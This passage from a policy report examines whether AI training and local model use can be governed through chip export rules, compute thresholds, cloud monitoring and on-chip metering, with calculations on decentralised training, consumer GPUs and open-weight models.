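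The table also leaves out the many experiments companies run before the final training run. Epoch AI found that the final run was a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A rival that already knew the training method could skip some of those experiments.

### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for one developer training across several datacentres, and "decentralised" for training on pools of computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator.

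Large companies have good reasons to distribute training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes building smaller datacentres near power stations with spare capacity and running them as one cluster. Its example, as Rahman describes it, joins 23 large sites with 4,800 km of optical fibre and draws 10 gigawatts. Such a network would ease local electricity shortages, but it would use only datacentre chips.

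Decentralised projects have to work with slow connections, so they have found several ways to send less data. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each machine takes many training steps on its own before it shares the accumulated change. The researchers tried up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic by as much as 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

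Teams can also shrink what they send by rounding the gradients to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest ones and saving the rest for a later exchange. A project called Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model, in this way and compressed its exchanges 146-fold with negligible damage. A home connection would need about 21 hours to exchange a model of that size uncompressed, and about nine minutes at Covenant's compression.

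A third approach splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This lets computers with little memory take part. The approach also suits large models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the computation. The company Pluralis used a version of it to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers.

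Going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo loses as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that rate to 10,000 machines and gets a sixfold loss. With that loss, a run worth 10²⁶ operations would take over 600,000 machine-years on the desktops above. The estimate extrapolates far beyond eight machines, and better methods could reduce the loss.

Rahman's estimates are less hopeful at large scale. They assume datacentre chips scattered over many small sites with home-grade connections. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times what it would in one place. For 10²⁶ operations the hardware costs about $3.8 billion, and the model is only as good as one trained in a single datacentre with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The small sites lack the memory for a larger model, so they train a small one on far too much text. Rahman nonetheless concludes that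 developers could exceed every existing legal threshold this way, at a cost they would currently find unattractive. The calculations rest on experiments with at most 16 machines and 16 billion parameters, so the figures for the largest runs are rough.

### How large these runs have become

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising. The model scored about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly level with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model of the same period. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which runs on a laptop, scored 140.8.

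Covenant-72B is the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. According to Rahman, it matched Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B after training on substantially fewer tokens. It used 0.1 per cent of Grok 4's computation, which agrees with the figure in Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Alexander adds that the largest successful decentralised run still used specialised AI chips, in different places. The record for decentralised training therefore gives little evidence about training without such chips.

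Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs about five and a half years after the end of 2025.

Epoch AI doubts that the trends in decentralised training will hold, because somebody has to supply the machines. The largest active network it found was about 300 times slower than a frontier datacentre. Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the biggest volunteer computing project ever, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train GPT-4. Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose miners have spent around $30 billion on equipment. That sum would buy a datacentre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin shows how much money a decentralised network can attract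 when it pays its members. However, its machines can't train a model, so the money would have to be spent on AI chips.

Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It expects them to produce larger open models that remain some way behind the frontier.

### Warehouses full of gaming cards

Unlike volunteers, a government can buy consumer graphics cards in bulk and put them all in one building. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before GPT-5 came out, examines what China could gain from doing so.

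A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a datacentre chip and gives three to six times as many theoretical operations per dollar. IAPS estimates that a well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of them over ten years. Better enforcement would reduce the total by about two-thirds. Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards with more memory and new casings for AI work, according to press reports that IAPS cites.

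Consumer cards are also slower in practice. IAPS expected a datacentre chip to train large models about three times as fast as a consumer card in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035, with the gap growing because datacentre chips improve more quickly. It still concluded that the stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, provide the computing power IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. The stockpile would not keep China level with the frontier.

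A top gaming card peaks at about 100 trillion operations a second. A million of them running at 30 per cent of peak would finish 10²⁶ operations in 39 days, if the connections between them were fast enough. They would cost around $2.5 billion and, at about 575 watts each, draw more than half a gigawatt. A government could avoid restricted chips this way, but it would have to build a datacentre as visible as any other.

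IAPS estimated that the stockpile of gaming cards would provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, and thought China would use it only if domestic chips, smuggling and foreign cloud services all fell short. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have since brought in far better hardware in large numbers.

### Five to ten per cent of the world's devices

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes long scenarios about AI, made a similar calculation for phones and home computers. In its scenario *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, the United States and China agree to control AI chips together, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. The agreement works only if neither country can secretly train a frontier model on devices the agreement doesn't cover.

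Plan A estimates that training a strong model without datacentre chips would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers working together, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten. The estimate assumes that a determined state has solved the engineering problems and uses enough devices to make up for their slow connections and small memories. Alexander concludes that the Chinese government might conceivably enlist that many devices, but couldn't do it secretly. His reading is sympathetic, since some of his writing went into Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains.

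The percentage is hard to assess because Alexander's post gives neither the size of the model nor the losses assumed. A simple calculation suggests a smaller share. Dunnmon and colleagues credited 70 million American PCs with 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second each. At only 1 per cent of that speed, those PCs could perform 10²⁶ operations in 11 days. Plan A therefore assumes either enormous losses and much weaker devices or a far larger model. Epoch AI earlier forecast that training runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, and a run of that size would take the same PCs 60 years at the same speed.

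The argument about secrecy holds even at a much lower percentage, because one per cent of the world's phones and computers is still tens of millions of machines, used by tens of millions of people.

Plan A's estimate also holds only for a limited time. According to Alexander, production of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s at present growth rates, and an AI-driven boom could bring that forward. Plan A includes measures for that case.

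### What small machines can train

Most of what people want from training doesn't require a new model. They start from published weights, and the work shrinks accordingly.

**Fine-tuning** means continuing to train a finished model on a small amount of specialised text. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, about 7.5 million words, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 15 hours on the desktop assumed above. People usually freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which avoids storing gradients for the whole model. A hospital could use this method to adapt a model to its own records without the records leaving the building. The same method can remove a developer's safeguards, and chip controls prevent neither use.

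Distillation takes more work, mostly to get the stronger model's answers. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens written by a stronger one takes about 18 days on one desktop. Generating those tokens on the four Macs that run Muse Spark Open would take more than ten months. Buying them from a hosted service at Kimi K2.6's price would cost $4,000.

A provider can detect purchases on that scale and cut the buyer off, but not once the stronger model can be downloaded. A distilled model also tends not to surpass its teacher, so distillation spreads abilities that already exist.

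Distillation lets Chinese companies do more with a limited supply of chips, because the American company has already done the compute-heavy work on its own hardware. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls for this reason. These companies still train the resulting models on datacentre chips, though fewer than they would otherwise need.

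**Reinforcement learning** has two parts with very different needs. First, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program scores them. Then a training step adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored best. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, so separate machines can do it without exchanging data with each other, even using weights that are a few updates out of date.

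Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributed machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model. The machines that wrote attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. xAI reportedly used as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the first stage of training. If a frontier model did the same and the four-to-one ratio held, about 40 per cent of its training operations could in principle run on scattered machines.

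Memory and bandwidth make that hard in practice. Each machine or small cluster has to hold the entire model, which takes about 500 GB for a trillion parameters even at 4 bits each. It also has to download every new version of the weights, which takes more than three and a half hours at the average American home speed of 310 megabits a second. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting. The other 60 per cent of the work would still need chips with fast connections.

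### What a frontier run still needs

The chips that make large training runs practical come from a narrow supply chain whose bottlenecks all matter more for training a model than for running one copy of it.

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, which can read several terabytes a second from them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have made nearly all of it. Desktop machines can use slower memory because 36 tokens a second is enough for one user, but when training hardware sits idle for lack of data, most of the money spent on it is wasted. Fast interconnects matter for the same reason, since they let thousands of chips average their gradients many times an hour rather than occasionally.

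Manufacturing the processors depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines. China's weakness here is hard to measure. Tang and Tran cite an estimate which implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million accelerators comparable to the H200 in 2026. But SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips. It calculated that 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity, would yield millions of Ascend dies a month. If both are right, something other than wafer capacity is limiting output, most likely low yields and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

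Huawei had also been living partly on a stock of dies from TSMC, which SemiAnalysis expected to run out within nine months.

American companies face limits too. Epoch AI forecast 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 and judged that electricity was most likely to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

The best evidence that the chip shortage limits developers is the efforts of Moonshot, which published the strongest open model of 2026, to get more chips. In July 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a model much larger than Kimi K3. That month, a White House official said Moonshot had built K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting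 Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers with banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents, and 32 servers would be a very small cluster for such a company.

The clearest example came later that month, when Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian datacentre within days of the new US rule on remote access (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). A company that could train its next model on desktop computers would have had little reason to sign that deal. The deal also makes it easier to believe the unnamed sources in The Business Times who expect Moonshot's releases to slow down.

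Even the forecast predicts only a delay. Moonshot can still use Chinese chips, whatever Nvidia hardware it already has access to, and better algorithms. It launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and usually releases a major model every six months, so the next is due around January 2027. If K4 arrives then, at the size Chen describes, the loss of the Indonesian chips will have mattered less than the sources expect.

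## What export rules and monitoring cover

Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal because American export law now applies to datacentre chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The same law leaves out almost every desktop computer, including the ones that run the strongest open models.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gives each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. The technical definitions are in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

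### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest TPP counts. The Bureau adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. It ignores gains from sparsity, where the chip skips zeros and so does less work than its advertised speed implies.

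The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic in square millimetres

Only logic with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area used to calculate performance density. Without a density limit, a designer could stay under a TPP limit by making several small, fast chips instead of one large one. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the highest density limit if its logic covers 270 mm² or less, about a third of the area of an H100.

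| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that its maker has not "designed or marketed" for datacentres stays off the list if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more, the chip is on the list, but exporters shipping it to China can use an exception that lets them notify the Bureau and wait for its answer instead of applying for a licence.

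### Four chips against the lines

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card does about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its general-purpose units, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 3,400. Its matrix units do about 419 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 6,700, and the export rules use the higher figure.

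Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark at 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, assuming sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the sparsity assumption, then multiplying by 4 bits, gives a TPP of 2,000.

Willison puts the M3 Ultra at 26 trillion operations a second, and Apple claims a 4.3-fold increase for the M5 Ultra, which would bring it to about 112 trillion. If those are 16-bit operations, the M5 Ultra's TPP is about 1,800, not counting its Neural Engine, a separate AI processor that would add to the total. The chip would reach 4,800 only if its actual TPP were more than two and a half times this estimate.

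| Chip | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit | Memory bandwidth | Licence to ship to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 330% | 3,350 GB/s | Needed |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 140% | 1,792 GB/s | Exception, after notice to the Bureau |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 2,000 | 42% | 273 GB/s | Not needed under 3A090 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | about 1,800 | about 38% | 1,200 GB/s | Not needed under 3A090 |

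The DGX Spark and the M5 Ultra both exceed 1,600, so they could be on the list if their logic were dense enough. The DGX Spark would need a logic area of 625 mm² or less. The datacentre exemption covers both because their makers sell them for desktop use. Apple advertises the Mac Studio for "AI inference with frontier-class models", but the exemption depends on where a chip is meant to be used, so a maker can promote a desktop for running large models and still qualify.

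Linking several machines also doesn't change whether export rules cover them. The four Macs that run Muse Spark Open have a combined TPP of about 7,200, but the limits apply to each chip separately. ECCN 4A090 covers a computer only if it contains a chip that meets them.

Other export rules can still apply. An exporter may need a licence to send even ordinary goods to a military buyer or to a company on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. Very few private users fall into either group, and none of these rules restrict an American who buys a Mac in the United States.

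Server processors can't rely on the exemption, because their makers sell them for datacentres. The Intel processor that *CoX-MoE* rated at 144 trillion operations a second would have a TPP of about 2,300 if those are 16-bit operations, just below the 2,400 threshold at which chips of moderate density come under 3A090.b. It would be listed only if its logic covered 720 mm² or less. Chipmakers keep adding faster matrix instructions to server processors, so some ordinary servers may need licences before any desktop does.

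TPP is a reasonable measure of how useful a chip is for training, which needs a great deal of arithmetic, but a poor measure of how well a chip runs a large model for one person. An H100 has nearly nine times the TPP of an M5 Ultra but less than three times its memory bandwidth, and it has 80 GB of memory, while the M5 Ultra can have up to 512 GB. The RTX 5090 has only 32 GB, too little for a strong model, yet export law restricts it more tightly than a Mac that can hold GLM-5.2. Lowering the TPP limit enough to cover the M5 Ultra would also cover gaming cards with little more than a quarter of the RTX 5090's speed.

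One rule does apply to nearly all powerful chips, including those in desktops, but only at the factory, so shops and their customers don't have to do anything. When a chip manufacturer or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for datacentres. It can overcome the presumption if an approved designer certifies the chip's TPP and density, or by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A desktop chip as large as the M5 Ultra almost certainly has more than that, so the factory needs the designer's certificate to ship it freely. The rule is meant to prevent cases like the one in which TSMC made dies for a Huawei proxy.

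### Limits on memory speed

Memory bandwidth matters more than TPP for local use, and the Bureau has begun to set limits on it. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for shipments from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, meets both conditions.

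The M5 Ultra has less than a fifth of the bandwidth that the January limits permit. However, those limits only determine how officials treat an export application, and shipping a Mac doesn't require one.

The rule sets many conditions on H200 sales. China's purchases of a given chip, measured in TPP, can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must check the identity of anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give the Bureau a list of remote users from China and seven other places. On the same day, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

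If the buyer rents out the chips, one condition requires the exporter to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless the Bureau agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese company from training a model on rented, licensed H200s and publishing the weights. It is the only condition that could directly affect what private users can download. It has had little effect so far, since Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late April. It also appears not to cover a company that trains on chips it owns and doesn't rent out.

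The limits closest to desktop performance are older and less public. In April 2025 the government sent letters to chipmakers requiring licences for some chips that the published rules did not cover. One was Nvidia's H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but reads memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than an H100. Press reports described limits of 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for connections to other chips, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined.

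The M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth is 1,200 GB/s, about 14 per cent below the reported limit of 1,400. Its external ports are far too slow to bring total bandwidth to 1,700. A successor with 17 per cent more memory bandwidth would pass 1,400, but Apple wouldn't need a licence for that reason alone, because a letter of this kind binds only the company that receives it. Still, a desktop's memory bandwidth is now close to a limit designed for datacentre inference chips.

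The Bureau separately controls high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, under category 3A090.c. The category doesn't cover memory in the same package as a processor whose main function is computing.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips abroad that it could not import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that cloud computing was not an export, a view the Bureau repeated in 2014.

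In May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters as well as on where the chips go (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

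The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the remote renting of advanced chips. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a datacentre that supplies a large volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a datacentre starts supplying such companies after it has bought the chips. Datacentres that were already supplying them when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

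"Large" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total includes all chips in datacentres that are linked to work as a unit. A customer who rented smaller amounts at several unconnected sites would therefore seem to stay below the limit, though training one model across such sites is difficult.

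This restricts developers more when they need larger clusters. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. They could do the arithmetic for training DeepSeek-V3 in less than six months, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 70 years. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to fine-tune a large model or train a modest one, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

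The Bureau cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, so the rule also limits hosted services. By the IAPS estimate of 8,000 chatbot users per H200, a datacentre at the threshold could serve about six million people a month. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers smuggling likely. Sales to American companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule formally repeals a 2025 rule that would have required licences worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

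This rule does not cover someone who runs a model at home, even if they are Chinese and own many machines. About 6,700 M5 Ultra Macs would have a combined TPP of 12 million and cost $37 million in the 96 GB version. Pinggy estimates that H100 servers with the same TPP cost $19 million to $38 million. But the Macs contain no chip on the list, so they would add nothing to the total. They would be poorly suited to training a model, and separate US controls on Chinese supercomputers might apply.

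Congress may tighten the chip rules further. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, written after the January rule, mentions separate legislation on cloud access, though the Bureau has since restricted that access itself. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Tighter limits on datacentre chips would not affect the M5 Ultra or the DGX Spark unless Congress also narrowed the exemption for chips sold for other uses.

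### Counting training operations

Laws for monitoring AI development mostly use thresholds based on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2025 California law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

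These thresholds depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain, which relies on voluntary testing, all lack an independent technical way to check whether developers have reported accurate figures or disclosed every run.

Someone who downloads a model doesn't train it, so the thresholds don't apply. Fine-tuning at home falls far below them. For example, fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about one six-millionth of the operations in the EU threshold.

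Counting inference as well would not change this. The four Macs perform about 3 × 10¹² operations a second when Muse Spark Open writes at 36 tokens a second, so they would need more than 100,000 years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

The EU rules can still affect a local model through its developer, who may have tested it before release. After release, the developer has much less to report, because it has no logs from copies running on other people's computers. If it hosted the model itself, it could review its logs after an incident.

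### Checking who rents computing

For billing, cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable for monitoring now. The records don't cover customers' own machines, and no one combines them across companies.

Governments could also require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks do. The revoked order would have required this for foreign customers of American cloud services. The strongest customer checks now in force are probably those in the export rules, which require datacentres to investigate who owns the companies they serve. The revoked order also set a reporting threshold for datacentres with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Four Macs reach about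 4.5 × 10¹⁴, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of that.

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies add up the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. The companies would not need to look at the customer's data or code. But a customer could divide the work among several providers, and small jobs, such as the $200 run that removed Llama 2 Chat's safeguards, would never set off a warning.

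Providers can also try to identify what a customer is doing from signals such as power draw, network traffic and processor use. Classifiers trained on such data from a supercomputer at MIT recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

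None of these checks would reveal a local run, because the user has no provider. A utility company would see the electricity use, but the amount would be small. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, while four Macs at their peak use about 29 kWh a day, close to what an average American household uses for everything else. The paper notes that even at datacentre scale, power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published error rates for the method.

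A provider might notice a local user only when that person downloads the model. A site such as Hugging Face has a record of the transfer, but the record doesn't show whether the person ran the model or what they used it for. Users can also pass the file on once they have it.

### Checks built into the chip

Some proposals would build monitoring into the hardware, including location verification, which aims to show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away, allowing for the round trip. An owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make the answer arrive faster than light allows. The method fails if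 someone extracts the key or if the server is too far away to give a useful limit.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring location checks on chips that need export licences. These checks could expose smuggled H100s but would not apply to Macs. Even if Apple added them, they would show a computer's location but not whether it was running a language model.

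On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three designs. James Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence when it runs out. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Having many blocks provides redundancy, but no single enclosure protects them, so an attacker can get at any of them.

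Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, which would check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. Nvidia built them for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware, so they would work best with companies that want to comply.

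None of these designs has a working prototype. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If chipmakers started now, the feature would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034, but the computers people already use for local models would still have no meter.

A meter on consumer chips would also have trouble distinguishing a language model from a game. The four Macs would perform about 10²⁰ operations in a year of generating text continuously. A gaming card capable of 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform almost as many if it ran at 30 per cent of capacity for two hours every night. Any limit that allowed people to play games would therefore allow them to run a strong model. A meter could work for training because a frontier training run takes millions of times as many operations.

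### Coverage by instrument

The table gives the reach of each instrument as of December 2026, including proposals that no government has put into force.

| Instrument | Object | Training | Hosted use | Local use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 3A090 and 4A090 | Datacentre chips, the fastest gaming cards, and computers that contain them | Restricts supply to Chinese developers | Restricts how many copies Chinese companies can run | None for Macs or the DGX Spark; notice before shipping an RTX 5090 to China |
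| January 2026 licensing policy | H200-class chips shipped from the US to China | Allows some sales, with conditions | Requires checks on remote users | Only through the limit on transferring weights |
| November 2026 remote access rule | Datacentres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Requires a licence for large rented clusters | Requires a licence, except for recommender systems | None |
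| Factory presumption | Large advanced chips leaving a factory or packaging company | Makes secret chip orders harder | Makes secret chip orders harder | None for users; the designer certifies the chip |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Developers of large models | Duties to assess and reduce risk | Incident reports from the developer | No duties for users |
| US reporting at 10²⁶ operations | Developers of large models | Revoked in January 2025 | Did not apply | Did not apply |
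| Cloud records and customer checks | Customers who rent chips | Can identify large users | Can identify customers and cut them off | None |
| Power monitoring | Datacentres | Can find large sites | Can find large sites | None in practice |
| Location verification (proposed) | Chips that need export licences | Could expose smuggled chips | Could expose smuggled chips | None |
| On-chip metering (proposed) | Datacentre accelerators | Could count or cap operations | Could count or cap operations | None, unless chipmakers add it to consumer chips |

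## Controls that could still reach local use

Export rules and datacentre monitoring have little effect on a model that someone has downloaded to a desktop computer. Some writers conclude that governments should stop expecting chip controls to govern local use and intervene elsewhere, but they disagree about where. Weights pass from a developer to a website, and from there to a private computer or a hosting company. A government could intervene at any of these stages, or help people prepare for the harm that misuse could cause them.

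| Where control could act | What it could reach | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Models that nobody has published yet | The US and China, because Chinese companies make most of the strong open models |
| Access to closed models | Weights and hosted services of closed developers | The US alone, for American models |
| Download sites and hosting companies | Companies that distribute or run open models | Every country with a large site or cloud industry |
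| Computers and memory | New machines | The US, South Korea and China at least |
| Checks at the moment of use | Models that companies run for customers | Providers and the governments that regulate them |
| Adaptation | The damage, whichever model helped to cause it | Nobody, since each country or company can act alone |

Adaptation, which means preparing the likely targets, is the only one that helps against copies people already have.

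### Before the weights are public

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls have to act at a chokepoint before developers publish the weights, because developers lose control of them afterward. Publishing the weights also takes them outside American export rules, which generally exclude freely available information.

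The mildest proposal is to test models before release. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the same mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further and argues that reviews have no force unless the government also bans the models that fail.

Critics usually object that such a ban would stop only the law-abiding. The reporter Tony Peng, whom Tech Policy Press quotes, points out that weights spread around the world in minutes, so American companies would lose access while bad actors abroad downloaded the file. Tech Policy Press replies that opponents of gun control say the same about guns, but the comparison is weak in one respect, because a gun can't be copied for free. A better reply is that a company that gives models away to win foreign customers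 has less reason to do so if those customers can't legally use them. A product director at Z.ai, for example, told an interviewer in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models.

Governments can test a model before its weights are released, even when the developer is Chinese. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers for over a week before its deadline for publishing the weights. The British and American governments tested the model during that time but had no power to stop the release.

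Testing could amount to a ban, depending on the standard a model has to meet. The US government already runs something close to a licensing system for closed models, under a framework it has not published. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies currently hold back a dangerous model until they can show the government that its safeguards against hacking work. An open-weight developer can't show this, because anyone can train the safeguards out. If the government applied the same standard to open models, all those above a certain level of ability would fail.

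*Responsibility follows control*, an essay that favors placing most rules on whoever controls a product or its use, accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting open releases. It would still block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only if rules on products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. That puts a government in a difficult position in biology, where the evidence may not appear until somebody has misused the model.

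### Ending the supply of new models

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-Chinese agreement on AI, contains the most drastic proposal. After 2030, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. Nobody would search for existing copies, so people could keep running them while other AI advanced.

This proposal depends on datacentre controls. Under Plan A, datacentres that train AI would have to publish basic facts about their work, including the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run. That information would be used to enforce the agreement's limits on what companies train. Private users' computers would stay outside the system, but developers would stop releasing new models for them. Both governments would have to agree, because a ban in one country would leave developers in the other free to publish.

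In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote part of Plan A, defends the ban partly by doubting that it would take much away. He says that recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and that a company that had spent $10 billion on a model in 2030 might not want to give it away. He still calls the ban a real loss of freedom.

The main objection concerns competition and power. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations made it in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet and supports the US military, and argues that sharing code lowered costs and gave generations of engineers a common body of knowledge to build on. Scott Alexander accepts much of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes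 that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, and that the choice could be between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs".

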